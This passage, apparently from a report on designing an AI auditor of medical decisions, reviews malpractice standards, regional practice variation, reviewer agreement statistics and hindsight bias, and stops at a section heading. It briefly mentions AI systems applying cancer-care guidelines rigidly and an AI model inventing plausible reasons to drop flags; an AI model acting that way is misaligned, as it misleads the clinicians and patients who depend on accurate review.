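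The family also argued that she should at least have told McCulloch about it. The Supreme Court disagreed and explained why with a hypothetical example. Suppose responsible doctors regard ten treatments as possible for a patient, but the treating doctor, supported by a responsible body of opinion, considers only four of them reasonable. The doctor must tell the patient about those four, and about having no treatment if that is also reasonable. The doctor need not mention the other six, even if the doctor knows that other responsible doctors would offer one of them.

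A patient may therefore never hear of a treatment that a respected part of the profession would have recommended. The court thought that requiring doctors to mention such treatments would be worse, because they would overwhelm patients with options. It also worried that doctors could not predict how a court, looking back through what one lawyer called a "retrospectoscope," would judge competing experts.

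An auditor applying these cases would have to examine the choice of treatment separately from the conversation with the patient. Urologist A explained the options before recommending monitoring. If A had left out surgery, which most American urologists still favoured in 2012, the recommendation could still have been defensible, but the omission probably would not have been.

### Custom and schools of thought in the United States

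In most accident cases, American courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, which concerned tugboats without working radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

For most of the twentieth century, American courts let doctors set their own standard. Peters (2024) explains in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* that under this rule a doctor who followed the profession's customs was not negligent. Courts doubted that jurors could judge medical practice, and they trusted doctors to put patients' interests first.

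Custom is hard to prove because expert witnesses usually don't know what share of doctors would have acted as the defendant did. Some patients are also so unusual that no customary treatment exists. By 2000, about 40% of states had replaced custom with the standard of a reasonable physician, and in many others judges let experts testify about good care without mentioning custom.

A strict custom rule would also make every minority practice negligent. American courts avoid this with the "two schools of thought" doctrine, which protects a doctor who follows one of several accepted methods. They have disagreed about how much support a method needs. Courts in Arizona and Florida required a "respectable minority" of doctors, while Pennsylvania courts in some cases required a "considerable number."

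The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania tried to settle the matter in *Jones v. Chidester* (1992). During an operation on Billy Jones's leg in 1979, Dr John Chidester kept blood out of the way with a tourniquet that he inflated and released at intervals. Jones was left with nerve damage and drop foot. Experts disagreed about whether the technique was acceptable. The trial judge told the jurors that a doctor is not liable for following a treatment that a "reputable and respected" body of experts supports, and they found for Chidester.

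The state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not addressed how many supporters a school of thought needs. It held that there must be a considerable number of recognised and respected supporters, though not necessarily a majority. The court reasoned that respected supporters ensure quality and that a considerable number of them shows general acceptance. It declined to set a figure, but required the doctor's expert to give factual reasons for believing that enough colleagues agreed.

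In an earlier case, *Brannan v. Lankenau Hospital* (1980), the same court held that support from a small minority of doctors was not enough to make a practice acceptable. Doctors had waited 16 hours before giving antibiotics to a patient whose oesophagus they might have pierced. An expert conceded that a "small respected body" of doctors would have waited for a firm diagnosis, but said that the great majority would not. An English court might have accepted the minority's view if its reasons were sound.

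Pennsylvania's courts do not apply the two schools of thought doctrine to diagnosis. Brown (1993), in *Panacea or Pandora's Box*, describes a case in which a doctor diagnosed a two-year-old boy with an upper respiratory infection and the boy died of pneumonia. An appeal court held that the trial judge should not have instructed the jurors on the doctrine, because the experts disagreed about the diagnosis, not the treatment. Two opposing diagnoses can't both be right. But doctors often have to act before they know the diagnosis, as the consultants in Maynard did, and competent doctors can differ about what to do in the meantime.

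### A court that refused to count and a court that overruled a custom

In *Hood v. Phillips* (1977), the Texas Supreme Court refused to judge a treatment by how many doctors supported it. Dr John Phillips had treated Shelton Hood's emphysema by removing a carotid body, a small organ in the neck that helps control breathing. The accepted treatment was medication, oxygen, breathing machines and quitting smoking. According to Casebriefs' summary, Phillips testified that he had performed the operation between 1,200 and 1,500 times by 1966 and that it had helped 85% of his patients to some extent. Those figures don't show that the operation worked, because he had no comparable group of untreated patients.

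A lower appeals court had wanted the jury to hear about the respectable minority rule. The Texas Supreme Court instead asked whether a reasonable and prudent doctor would have given the same treatment in similar circumstances. It feared that mentioning a minority of doctors would suggest to jurors that they should decide malpractice by "a poll of the medical profession." Brown prefers the Supreme Court's test because it leaves room for experimental treatment. But the test gives jurors less guidance, since they still have to work out what a prudent doctor would have thought of an operation that few others performed.

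In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington ruled against a practice that an entire specialty followed. Barbara Helling had seen her ophthalmologists for years about irritation from her contact lenses. By the time they measured the pressure in her eyes, when she was 32, glaucoma had already destroyed much of her vision. Experts on both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court held the doctors negligent anyway, because the test was cheap, simple and harmless.

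The court's reasoning is weaker than it looks, because even a harmless test can cause many false alarms when a disease is this rare. Suppose the test wrongly suggests glaucoma in 2% of healthy people. Testing 25,000 people under 40 would then find one real case and cause about 500 false alarms, each needing further tests. The custom may still have been wrong, but Helling's case alone can't show that. An auditor could make the same mistake if it judged a custom by the file of one patient whom a cheap test would have saved.

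### The 2024 restatement

The American Law Institute is a private organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes restatements, which are influential but non-binding summaries of the law. In 2024 its members approved the final draft of its first restatement on medical malpractice, part of the *Restatement of the Law Third*.

Section 5 requires the care that other providers of the same kind would regard as competent in a similar situation. Custom is evidence of that standard but does not determine it.

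What doctors usually do can differ from what they regard as competent. Peters gives the example of diabetes patients, only one in four of whom was getting the recommended number of tests each year, fifteen years after a major study had shown the benefits of controlling blood sugar closely. A doctor who skipped the tests was following common practice, but colleagues might well have agreed that competent care included them. Under section 5, a patient could use those colleagues' opinion against the doctor.

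An early draft of the restatement included a presumption that customary practice met the standard. The drafters removed it in January 2024 after critics, mostly from the patients' side, objected. The restatement's comments still describe prevailing practice as usually competent. State courts decide whether to adopt the restatement, so its effect will vary by state.

The restatement's treatment of clinical guidelines is more controversial. Under a 2024 draft of section 6(b), a doctor's compliance with an authoritative guideline could be enough to show acceptable care, but a patient could not prove unacceptable care just by showing that the doctor departed from one. Stewart and Peck (2025), in *A Bridge Too Far*, call this unfair to patients. They point to conflicts of interest among guideline writers and to guidelines that contradict one another. They cite a count of nearly 3,000 guidelines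 from more than 350 organisations.

The rule may be more useful to an auditor than to a court. An auditor has good reason not to flag a decision that follows a sound, current guideline. A departure from one is only a reason to look more closely, because some AI systems have applied guidelines rigidly in cancer care. But Stewart and Peck's objection still applies, because an auditor that relies on a bad guideline will fail to flag bad care that follows it.

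### Australia's peer-opinion defence

Australia's High Court moved away from Bolam in *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992). A surgeon operated on a woman's nearly blind eye without warning her of a roughly 1 in 14,000 risk to her good eye, and she lost the sight in that eye. The court held that judges, not doctors, decide what warning a patient should receive.

Australian parliaments later restored part of the profession's protection. Under section 5O of New South Wales's Civil Liability Act 2002, professionals are not negligent if they show that their peers in Australia widely accepted their conduct as competent practice at the time. Acceptance need not be universal, and two opposing opinions can both be widely accepted. A court can disregard an opinion it considers irrational. The defence covers all professions, but it does not apply to warnings about the risk of death or injury. Other states have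 similar laws.

### Number of supporters and quality of reasons

| Test | Number of supporters | Who they must be | Quality of their reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolam, with Bolitho | No minimum | Responsible practitioners skilled in the field | Must withstand logical analysis |
| Jones v. Chidester | A considerable number, not necessarily a majority | Recognised and respected in the field | No separate test |
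| Hood v. Phillips | No count | A reasonable and prudent doctor | Must justify the treatment in the circumstances |
| 2024 restatement | No count, but custom is evidence | Similar medical providers | Must support a view that the care was competent |
| New South Wales, section 5O | Wide acceptance | Professional peers | Must not be irrational |

Counting a practice's supporters stops one eccentric expert from excusing a bad decision, and a court can do it without evaluating the medicine. But a new treatment has few supporters at first, even if it is better than the old one, and a small group of specialists may know more about a problem than everyone else.

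An AI auditor with access to millions of records could measure common practice far better than an expert witness can, but common practice can still be bad. Peters quotes the physician David Eddy, who warned that turning measured practice into the standard of care would risk making an inappropriate practice the norm.

Judging the reasons for a practice can expose a bad custom, as it did with the Hong Kong solicitors. But it requires a court or an auditor to evaluate professional reasoning, and a clever advocate can find a plausible reason for almost anything. An AI model can do the same, especially if it is instructed to drop any flag it can refute. An auditor should therefore look for reasons that competent practitioners give, not just reasons it can invent.

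An auditor should consider both how many specialists make a choice and their reasons for it. If 40% of a specialty makes the choice, the auditor should hesitate to call it an error unless the reasons are plainly bad. If only a handful do, their number proves little either way, and the auditor should rely more on their reasons and expertise. This is closer to the English approach than to Pennsylvania's, and it fits the definition of a defensible minority judgment, which requires both competent supporters and reasons.

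### Choosing a method and carrying it out

Even strong support for a method doesn't excuse a doctor who carries it out badly. In a separate opinion in Jones, Justice McDermott explained that the schools-of-thought doctrine concerns whether a doctor should have used a treatment at all, and that it protects a doctor who "properly administers" the treatment chosen. Experts could therefore accept Chidester's use of a tourniquet and still criticise him if he had left it inflated too long.

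The English cases also distinguish the decision to perform a procedure from how well it was performed. In Whitehouse, the central dispute was whether the obstetrician had pulled too hard with the forceps, not whether he should have tried them. In Maynard, the patient challenged the decision to take a tissue sample. Her injury didn't show that the surgeon had taken it badly, since a careful surgeon can cause the same damage.

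Urologists A and B both chose monitoring in 2012, and about 40% of comparable patients in the United States were getting it around that time. That is strong evidence that both choices were acceptable. But the argument for monitoring depends on repeat tests that can catch a dangerous cancer while doctors can still treat it. B never ordered those tests, so the patient got neither surgery nor monitoring, and an expert's defense of monitoring does not cover B's failure to test.

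B might reply that some doctors test much less often, an approach called watchful waiting. They mainly use it for older or sicker men who are unlikely to benefit from a cure. If B had decided to switch to it, an auditor would have to assess the switch as a new choice, including whether it suited this patient and whether he had agreed to it. But B's file records no such decision, and the patient had agreed to regular tests.

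### Whether a profession can excuse itself

Critics object that Bolam and the custom rule let a profession excuse its own bad habits. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a comment on Bolitho, describes considerable criticism of the test in the preceding years. In *F v R* (1983), an Australian case about a failure to warn, Chief Justice King observed that some practices develop because they protect the interests or convenience of the profession.

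Peters argues that customs can persist for a long time without good evidence. Doctors were once so confident in radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation for breast cancer, that they held up trials of it for decades. He argues that money can also influence customs. Cardiologists who perform invasive procedures recommend them far more often than those who don't, and doctors who own a laboratory or X-ray facility order more of its tests.

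Under Bolitho, a court can now reject an illogical practice however many doctors follow it, which answers part of this criticism. But the Supreme Court in McCulloch described this as something for "a rare case." The restatement goes further by letting patients challenge obsolete customs. The standard is still what medical providers regard as competent, though, so a mistaken belief shared by the whole profession could protect a doctor.

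Courts have a reason to be cautious about condemning a common practice, since they may order a doctor to pay compensation for doing what every teacher and colleague advised. An auditor can criticise a common practice without blaming an individual. For example, it could report that a hospital's doctors routinely skip a useful test and propose a change in policy, instead of marking each omission as that doctor's error.

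### Why liability is a poor guide for an auditor

The legal tests help define acceptable practice, but the result of a lawsuit is a poor label for whether someone made an error, because a patient also has to prove that the doctor's lapse caused harm. In Bolitho, the hospital admitted that a doctor should have come and still won, because the judge accepted that she would not have inserted the tube even if she had come. A reviewer trying to prevent the next death would still want to flag the missed visits. B's missed tests would also be errors even if the patient's cancer had never spread.

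Patients also lose some cases where the care was poor. They carry the burden of proof, and jurors who can't decide between the experts tend to side with the doctor. Peters summarises studies in which patients won only about half of the jury trials that independent medical experts thought they should have won. An auditor trained to treat every verdict for a doctor as proof of good care would learn to overlook real errors.

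A court may also accept reasons that were not the doctor's own. Dr Labinjoh decided against the anti-inflammatory because McCulloch was not in pain and had no clear diagnosis. Dr Bloomfield defended her decision partly by pointing to McCulloch's stomach trouble, which helped to show that a responsible doctor could have made the same choice. That is enough for a court, but a colleague who wants to help a doctor reason better would also ask what she had considered at the time.

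The legal minimum can also be too low a standard for teaching. A doctor may explain a treatment well enough to avoid liability but still leave the patient confused, and a reviewer could suggest a clearer explanation without calling the original an error. The suggestion needs much weaker evidence than an accusation would, if the reviewer words it as a suggestion and nobody counts it against the doctor.

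Malpractice law also focuses on individuals, although many failures have several causes. Hall's *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* quotes a note in which he and the restatement's other drafters acknowledge that "many bad outcomes result from poor system design" or from several mistakes that reinforce one another. B's clinic may have had no system for reminding doctors when a test was due. B would still have made an error, but an auditor that flagged only B would leave the next patient exposed to the same failure.

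## How far competent professionals differ, and how well they agree on what was an error

Expert witnesses can rarely say how common a practice is, but health researchers have measured this since the 1930s. They have repeatedly found that similar patients get very different care depending on where they live and which doctor they see. When other researchers asked experts to review the same cases and judge whether the care was good enough, the experts often disagreed.

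### Tonsils in New York, England and Vermont

In 1934 the American Child Health Association studied the tonsils of 1,000 New York schoolchildren. According to *Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence*, 61% of them had had their tonsils out by about age 11. School doctors examined the other children and recommended the operation for nearly half. The association then sent the children who hadn't been recommended for surgery to a second group of doctors, and those still not recommended to a third. Each group recommended surgery for roughly 40% to 50% of the children it saw. After three rounds, only 65 of the 1,000 children still had their tonsils and had not been advised to have them out.

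The share of children picked for surgery barely fell from one group of doctors to the next. A constant rate of 45% would cut 390 children to 215, then 118, then 65, which matches the number left at the end. If the doctors had shared a clear idea of which children needed surgery, the first group would have found nearly all of them and the later groups almost none. The doctors may instead have been picking out the worst tonsils among the children in front of them. An AI auditor could behave the same way if somebody keeps rerunning it on a file and telling it to look for more mistakes.

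Ayanian and Berwick (1991), in *Do physicians have a bias toward action*, tried to replicate the result with written cases. One group of paediatricians rated how likely they were to insert ear tubes, order an X-ray or send a child to the emergency room. Other doctors then saw only the cases in which the first group had been least likely to act. They were more inclined to insert ear tubes in these cases than the first group had been. They also seemed more inclined to order X-rays, but the evidence for this was weaker.

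In 1938 the British physician J. Alison Glover published *The incidence of tonsillectomy in school children*, the first survey of how tonsil surgery varied from place to place. Surgeons operated on 5.7 of every 100 schoolchildren in Blyth, 3.1 in Oxford, 2.2 in London and 1.0 in Cambridge, according to Glover's figures as reproduced by Goodman (2019) in *The Impact of Regional Health Services Research on Health and Health Care*. Poverty did not explain the differences, and Glover attributed them to doctors' opinions about when to operate.

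The totals also changed too fast for changes in children's health to explain. Recorded operations on pupils at public elementary schools in England and Wales rose from 42,004 in 1919 to 110,239 in 1931, then fell to 73,259 by 1934. In London they rose from 8,051 in 1924 to 12,179 in 1925. The medical officer of the London County Council (1925) noted that the schools had taken in many more young children that year, and that doctors referred young children for enlarged tonsils more often than older ones. The larger intake of young children explained only a quarter of the increase in referrals.

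*Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery* (Wennberg and Gittelsohn, 1973) divided Vermont into 13 areas according to which hospital the residents mostly used. It compared admissions, operations and spending, and reported wide differences between neighbouring communities. Surgeons removed tonsils from 13 of every 10,000 residents a year in one area and 151 in another. According to the New York Review of Books, a Vermont child's chance of having the operation ranged from 8% to nearly 70%, depending on the local hospital market.

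Wennberg lived on the line between two of these communities, Stowe and Waterbury, which are ten miles apart. Mahar writes in *Braveheart*, a profile in the magazine Dartmouth Medicine, that 70% of children in Stowe had lost their tonsils by age 15, compared with 20% in Waterbury. Wennberg's children went to school in Waterbury, but would have gone to school in Stowe if the family had lived about 100 yards further north.

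Differences in patients' health could explain part of any gap in surgery rates between regions. Goodman and Goodman (2017), in *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation*, point out that doctors diagnose and operate on almost every hip fracture, so rates of this surgery vary little between regions and closely follow the number of fractures. Rates vary much more for operations whose value doctors are unsure about, and doctors' uncertainty and habits generally explain more of this variation than differences in patients' health do.

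The Vermont figures could not show whether Stowe's children were getting too much surgery or Waterbury's too little. Wennberg and Gittelsohn admitted they could not say which rate was "a better allocation of resources," according to the Dartmouth Medicine profile. Answering that required comparing children who had the operation with similar children who did not. Goodman cites a 1984 trial in 91 children with frequent throat infections, in which surgery prevented an average of 1.2 sore throats a year over three years. Only about 10% of the children doctors had referred for the operation were in the trial.

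Better evidence has not led doctors to agree on when to remove children's tonsils. In *The impact of new evidence on regional variation in paediatric tonsillectomy*, van Munster, Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 21 studies from 12 countries. They found that regional rates differed more than tenfold only in the earliest studies, but they found no evidence that stricter criteria for surgery had reduced the variation. In Australia, rates still differed 6.5-fold between areas, according to a 2015 government report cited in *Sociodemographic associations of geographic variation in paediatric tonsillectomy and adenoidectomy*.

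### Wennberg's three kinds of care

Wennberg later divided medical care into effective, preference-sensitive and supply-sensitive care, because practice variation can mean different things for different treatments.

Effective care is treatment whose benefits far outweigh its risks. Wennberg (2011), in *Time to tackle unwarranted variations in practice*, puts the right rate at 100% of patients who need it under evidence-based guidelines. Goodman and Goodman's examples include aspirin for heart attacks and regular blood sugar tests for people with diabetes. If one hospital gives such a treatment much less often than another, it is probably leaving patients untreated. An auditor has good grounds to flag the omission of such a treatment unless the file contains a reason for it, such as an allergy.

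Care is preference-sensitive when the patient has at least two reasonable options with different benefits and harms, so the right choice depends on what the patient values. Wennberg's group found an example in Maine when they asked local doctors why some communities had so much more surgery for enlarged prostates, a common, noncancerous condition in older men. Bronner and Goodman (2022), in *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*, report that some doctors operated early to prevent trouble later, while others operated only to relieve symptoms and otherwise preferred to wait.

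Later research showed that the surgery made urination easier but caused incontinence and sexual problems much more often than doctors had realised. Patients who understood this wanted fewer operations, on average, than urologists were performing. But individual patients differed, and a man who can't sleep through the night may accept risks that another would refuse. The right rate for such an operation is therefore whatever rate would result if every patient were well informed and had a say. To judge whether a decision was right, an auditor has to look at what the doctor explained and whether the patient's wishes affected the choice, not just at which option they picked.

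Variation in preference-sensitive care can still indicate a problem. *Ethical issues with geographical variations in the provision of health care services* argues that large differences in care between similar populations probably don't come from the patients. If one surgeon's patients nearly all choose surgery and a colleague's nearly all refuse it, at least one surgeon is probably steering patients' decisions. A reviewer couldn't detect this from any single file, because each patient's choice looks reasonable on its own.

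Supply-sensitive care, such as hospital stays for chronic illness, repeat visits, scans and referrals to specialists, depends on how much capacity is nearby. A doctor treating worsening heart failure can often either admit the patient or adjust the treatment and monitor the patient at home. Guidelines may not settle the choice, and doctors with empty beds nearby tend to admit more people without noticing that the beds affect their decisions. In the 1980s, doctors in Boston used twice as many resources per patient as doctors in New Haven, although both cities had prestigious teaching hospitals. Bronner and Goodman report virtually no difference in death rates between the two cities' residents.

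An auditor that reviewed Boston's files one at a time would probably find each admission defensible, because the evidence of overuse is in the total number of admissions.

The same patient can receive more than one kind of care. For a man with low-risk prostate cancer, the choice between surgery and monitoring is preference-sensitive. Once he chooses monitoring, the repeat tests that urologist B never ordered are closer to effective care, because nearly every monitored man should get them.

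### Doctors' beliefs and the spread of monitoring

Patients' wishes appear to explain little of the regional difference in spending by Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. In *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019) asked American doctors and patients what they would want done in imaginary cases, then compared the answers with local Medicare spending. They used the label "cowboys" for doctors who recommended more intensive treatment for severely ill heart patients than guidelines supported. "Comforters" were doctors more willing to offer such patients palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering instead of prolonging life.

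Doctors' beliefs predicted regional spending better than patients' preferences or how doctors' practices were organised. Cutler and colleagues estimated that beliefs unsupported by clinical evidence were associated with 35% of Medicare's spending on end-of-life care and 12% of its spending on heart attack patients. These percentages are uncertain because they are statistical associations based on survey answers, but they suggest a risk in training an AI reviewer on local records. In a region where many doctors treat patients more intensively than guidelines support, that treatment would look normal, and the reviewer might flag doctors who favour palliative care.

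Practice can also change quickly. In a national registry run by the American Urological Association, the share of men with low-risk prostate cancer who were monitored rose from 26.5% in 2014 to 59.6% in 2021 (Cooperberg and colleagues, 2023, *Time Trends and Variation in the Use of Active Surveillance*).

Rates varied widely around the average. Urology practices monitored between 4% and 78% of their low-risk patients, and individual urologists monitored anywhere from none to all of theirs. A urologist with only a few such patients can easily end up at either extreme by chance, but the gap between whole practices is harder to attribute to chance.

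The registry's figure for 2014 is lower than the estimate of about 40% that Urology Times reported for 2010 to 2013. The two figures come from different groups of practices, neither of which is a random sample of American urologists. The true share in 2012, when A and B made their recommendations, is therefore uncertain, but monitoring was a substantial minority practice by either figure.

An auditor needs figures from around the date of the decision. One that had learned only from 2021 records might treat surgery for low-risk cancer in 2012 as a departure from normal practice, when most urologists were still recommending active treatment. Even in 2021, surgery could have been the right choice for a man who understood the risks and could not bear to live with an untreated cancer.

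### Measuring agreement with kappa

Records of what doctors do can't show whether other doctors would call an unusual choice an error, so researchers give the same cases to two or more experts and measure how often they agree. The raw percentage of agreement can be misleading, because reviewers who call most cases fine will agree often even if they disagree completely about which cases contain errors.

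Suppose two reviewers each read the same 100 files and call 10 of them errors. They pick the same file only 4 times.

| | Reviewer 2: error | Reviewer 2: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1: error | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Reviewer 1: no error | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

If two professionals each call 10 of the same 100 files errors, and 4 of those files are the same, they agree on 4 errors and 84 sound files, or 88% of cases. If each had picked 10 files at random, they would have agreed on about 82%, because both would call a file an error 1% of the time (10% × 10%) and sound 81% of the time (90% × 90%).

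Cohen's kappa measures how far two reviewers get beyond this chance level, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The same table shows what can happen when a hospital uses one expert's labels as its reference standard. Suppose it scores reviewer 1 against reviewer 2's labels, as it would score an AI auditor. Four of reviewer 1's 10 flags match, so precision is 40%, and recall is also 40%. Reviewer 1 would look like a poor auditor despite being as qualified as reviewer 2, and reviewer 2 would look equally poor if their roles were swapped.

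Kappa depends on how common errors are, so kappas from different studies are hard to compare. If the two reviewers had each called half the files errors and still agreed on 88%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.76. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the reviewers are right, so two cowboys reviewing a comforter's files could have a kappa close to 1 even if both were wrong.

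### How often experts agree on errors

Posner, Caplan and Cheney (1996), in *Variation in Expert Opinion in Medical Malpractice Review*, had 30 anaesthesiologists review 103 malpractice claims in their field. A pair of them independently judged whether the care in each claim was appropriate, and the two agreed on 62% of claims, with a kappa of 0.37. The researchers designed the study to remove the usual sources of bias, so lawyers shopping for a friendly witness can't explain the disagreements. But claims that reach an insurer are more likely to be disputable than a random sample of operations, so reviewers would probably agree more often about routine cases.

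For *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*, Hayward and Hofer (2001) had fourteen trained internists make 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven hospitals for American military veterans. The internists rated almost 23% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable with the best care, and 6% as probably or definitely preventable. The reliability of the ratings was 0.34 for two reviewers, on a scale where 1 means no disagreement. The reviewers also knew that the patients had died, which may have made the care look worse.

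A patient whose death is judged preventable may have been about to die anyway. After accounting for how sick the patients were and how much the reviewers varied, Hayward and Hofer estimated that with the best care, only 0.5% of the patients who died would have lived at least three more months in good cognitive health. They also found that if enough reviewers read a file, one will often believe strongly that different care would have saved the patient, even if the typical reviewer sees no error or thinks the error made little difference.

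Suppose ten reviewers each have a 10% chance of objecting to a sound decision, and their objections are independent. The chance that at least one of them objects is 65%. A hospital that counts an error whenever any reviewer objects will therefore count more errors as it adds reviewers, whether they are people or AI models. Something similar happened to the New York schoolchildren, who had three groups of doctors looking for a reason to operate.

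Pathologists might be expected to agree more, since they only have to say what is on a slide. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore and colleagues (2015) had 115 American pathologists each read 60 biopsies and compared their answers with the consensus diagnoses of three experts.

| Experts' diagnosis | Pathologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% |
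| Benign, without abnormal cells | 87% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 48% |
| All biopsies | 75% |

The 75% understates how often pathologists agree in everyday work, because the researchers included many more borderline slides than a pathologist normally sees. The low figure for atypia matters more here. The three experts were unanimous on only 75% of biopsies before they discussed them. In a follow-up cited in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), pathologists who read the same atypia slide twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

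An auditor could reasonably flag a pathologist who called an obvious invasive cancer benign. Flagging one who disagreed with the experts about atypia is much riskier, because the pathologist might have agreed with them on another day, and three other experts might have reached a different answer.

Scientists also disagree about one another's work. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Kim and colleagues report that one committee rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so a committee choosing at random would have rejected about three-quarters of those papers. The committees therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin.

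Some apparent disagreement arises because reviewers notice different things. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, one human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points another made about the same paper, and an AI reviewer raised 27.1%. Yet scientists who rated the same criticism usually agreed on whether it was correct, so a reviewer who didn't mention a problem may well accept it once someone points it out.

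### Missing information and medical ambiguity

For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well language models answer health questions, 186 physicians judged whether models' replies met particular criteria, and nearly every case went to exactly two of them. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the 60,896 judgments in February 2026 and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

Few of these disagreements arose because some physicians were stricter than others. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their ratings. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual rating habits lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Disagreement rates also differed little between medical specialties.

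The kind of uncertainty in the question made a bigger difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the questions by whether more information could resolve the uncertainty.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when context was missing or the wording was ambiguous as when there was no uncertainty. Genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference.

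The physicians were judging replies, not choosing treatments, so this result doesn't show that doctors agree on treatment when the medicine is uncertain. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a good reply explains both options and makes clear that nobody knows which is better. If they had been asked whether to remove a child's tonsils in 1934, the ambiguity would presumably have mattered a great deal.

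Reviewers who share the same view of good care may still disagree about an incomplete file because they assume different facts. If the file doesn't say why a test never happened, one reviewer may assume that the patient refused and another that the doctor forgot. In that case, calling the doctor will help more than adding a third reviewer, and an auditor should ask for the missing fact before it flags an error.

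Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because the categories in the table accounted for only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Some of the rest may be inconsistency within individual physicians, as with the pathologists, but Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure it because no physician rated the same case twice.

### Why common practice is not always acceptable practice

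An auditor that passed every choice made by more than a set share of professionals would be treating common practice as the standard of care, when it is only evidence of that standard.

For decades, reviewers would readily have accepted tonsil surgery. Dwyer-Hemmings (2018), in *'A Wicked Operation'*, writes that surgeons operated on more than 80,000 British schoolchildren in 1927. Many believed that infected tonsils could spread disease through the whole body, and some eminent surgeons wanted to remove every child's. Surgeons also earned a fee for each operation. In 1936 a previously healthy three-year-old in Brighton died minutes into a tonsillectomy that a doctor had recommended for a "cold and temperature." At the inquest, neither the coroner nor the father questioned whether the child had needed the operation.

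By the end of the 1970s, many doctors and politicians regarded the operation as a "dangerous fad." In 1936, an auditor with perfect records would have approved of the operation in Brighton and might have flagged the doctors who refused to perform it. Still, calling each of those operations an individual surgeon's error would be harsh, since most of the profession would have defended them based on what it believed at the time.

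A rare practice can turn out to be right. T. B. Layton, a surgeon at Guy's Hospital in London, published against tonsillectomy from 1914 onwards. Another practitioner told the Royal Society of Medicine that he had removed only part of his own child's tonsils, and the audience responded with "loud cries of disapproval." This milder operation was half as likely to cause bleeding afterwards. Monitoring low-risk prostate cancer was also unusual before it became the majority choice.

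These examples come from minorities whose views later gained support. Many other minorities favored useless treatments and are now forgotten, and a rare choice is more likely to be an error than a common one. Not all opponents of tonsillectomy had good evidence, either. Layton relied largely on personal experience, and others argued that the tonsils probably protected against disease when nobody yet knew what they did. An auditor at the time would have had to judge each doctor's reasons for refusing to operate, without knowing that opinion would later turn their way.

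Counts can also be hard to interpret because they usually describe patients, not doctors. Suppose 100 urologists have 10 low-risk patients each, and 40% of all these patients get monitoring. Every urologist might monitor 4 of the 10, which would mean they all accept monitoring for some men. Or 40 urologists might monitor all their patients and 60 might monitor none. In the second case, we don't know whether the 60 think their colleagues are wrong or would just choose differently themselves. The only way to find out is to ask them whether a competent urologist could have chosen monitoring, rather than what they would have done.

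A choice can also be common because of spare beds, fees or a local teacher's preference, so how much weight its popularity deserves depends on the evidence for it. By 2012, urologists who recommended monitoring could point to studies that had followed monitored men for years. Surgeons who recommended tonsillectomy in 1930 had far more colleagues who agreed with them, but the first randomized trial of the operation did not appear until 1963.

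## How knowing the outcome distorts review, and how to prevent it

Some reviewers judge the same file more harshly and others more leniently, so averaging several opinions cancels out some of the disagreement. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that the reviewers share. If they all know that the patient died, they will all tend to judge the care more harshly, and the average of ten opinions can be as wrong as a single opinion.

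### Hindsight bias and outcome bias in people

Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four possible endings had been. People who weren't told the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. People told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with 21% among those who weren't told the ending. In a later experiment in the same paper, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, and they still rated the reported ending as too likely.

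Outcome bias can appear even when nobody disputes the odds. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to judge a doctor who chose bypass surgery for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and lengthen his life expectancy by five years, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision higher when told the operation had succeeded than when told the man had died, although the risk was 8% either way and his death was not evidence about the doctor's reasoning.

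*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated this experiment with 692 people. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could notice the contrast and correct for it. The effect was about 0.77 standard deviations, larger than in the original. Even people who said outcomes should not count when judging a decision gave lower ratings after a death.

The two biases need different remedies. A reviewer with hindsight bias misjudges how likely the harm was, so showing them how often similar patients came to harm may help. That won't help a reviewer who already accepts the 8% figure and still marks the doctor down.

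### The effect on professional reviewers

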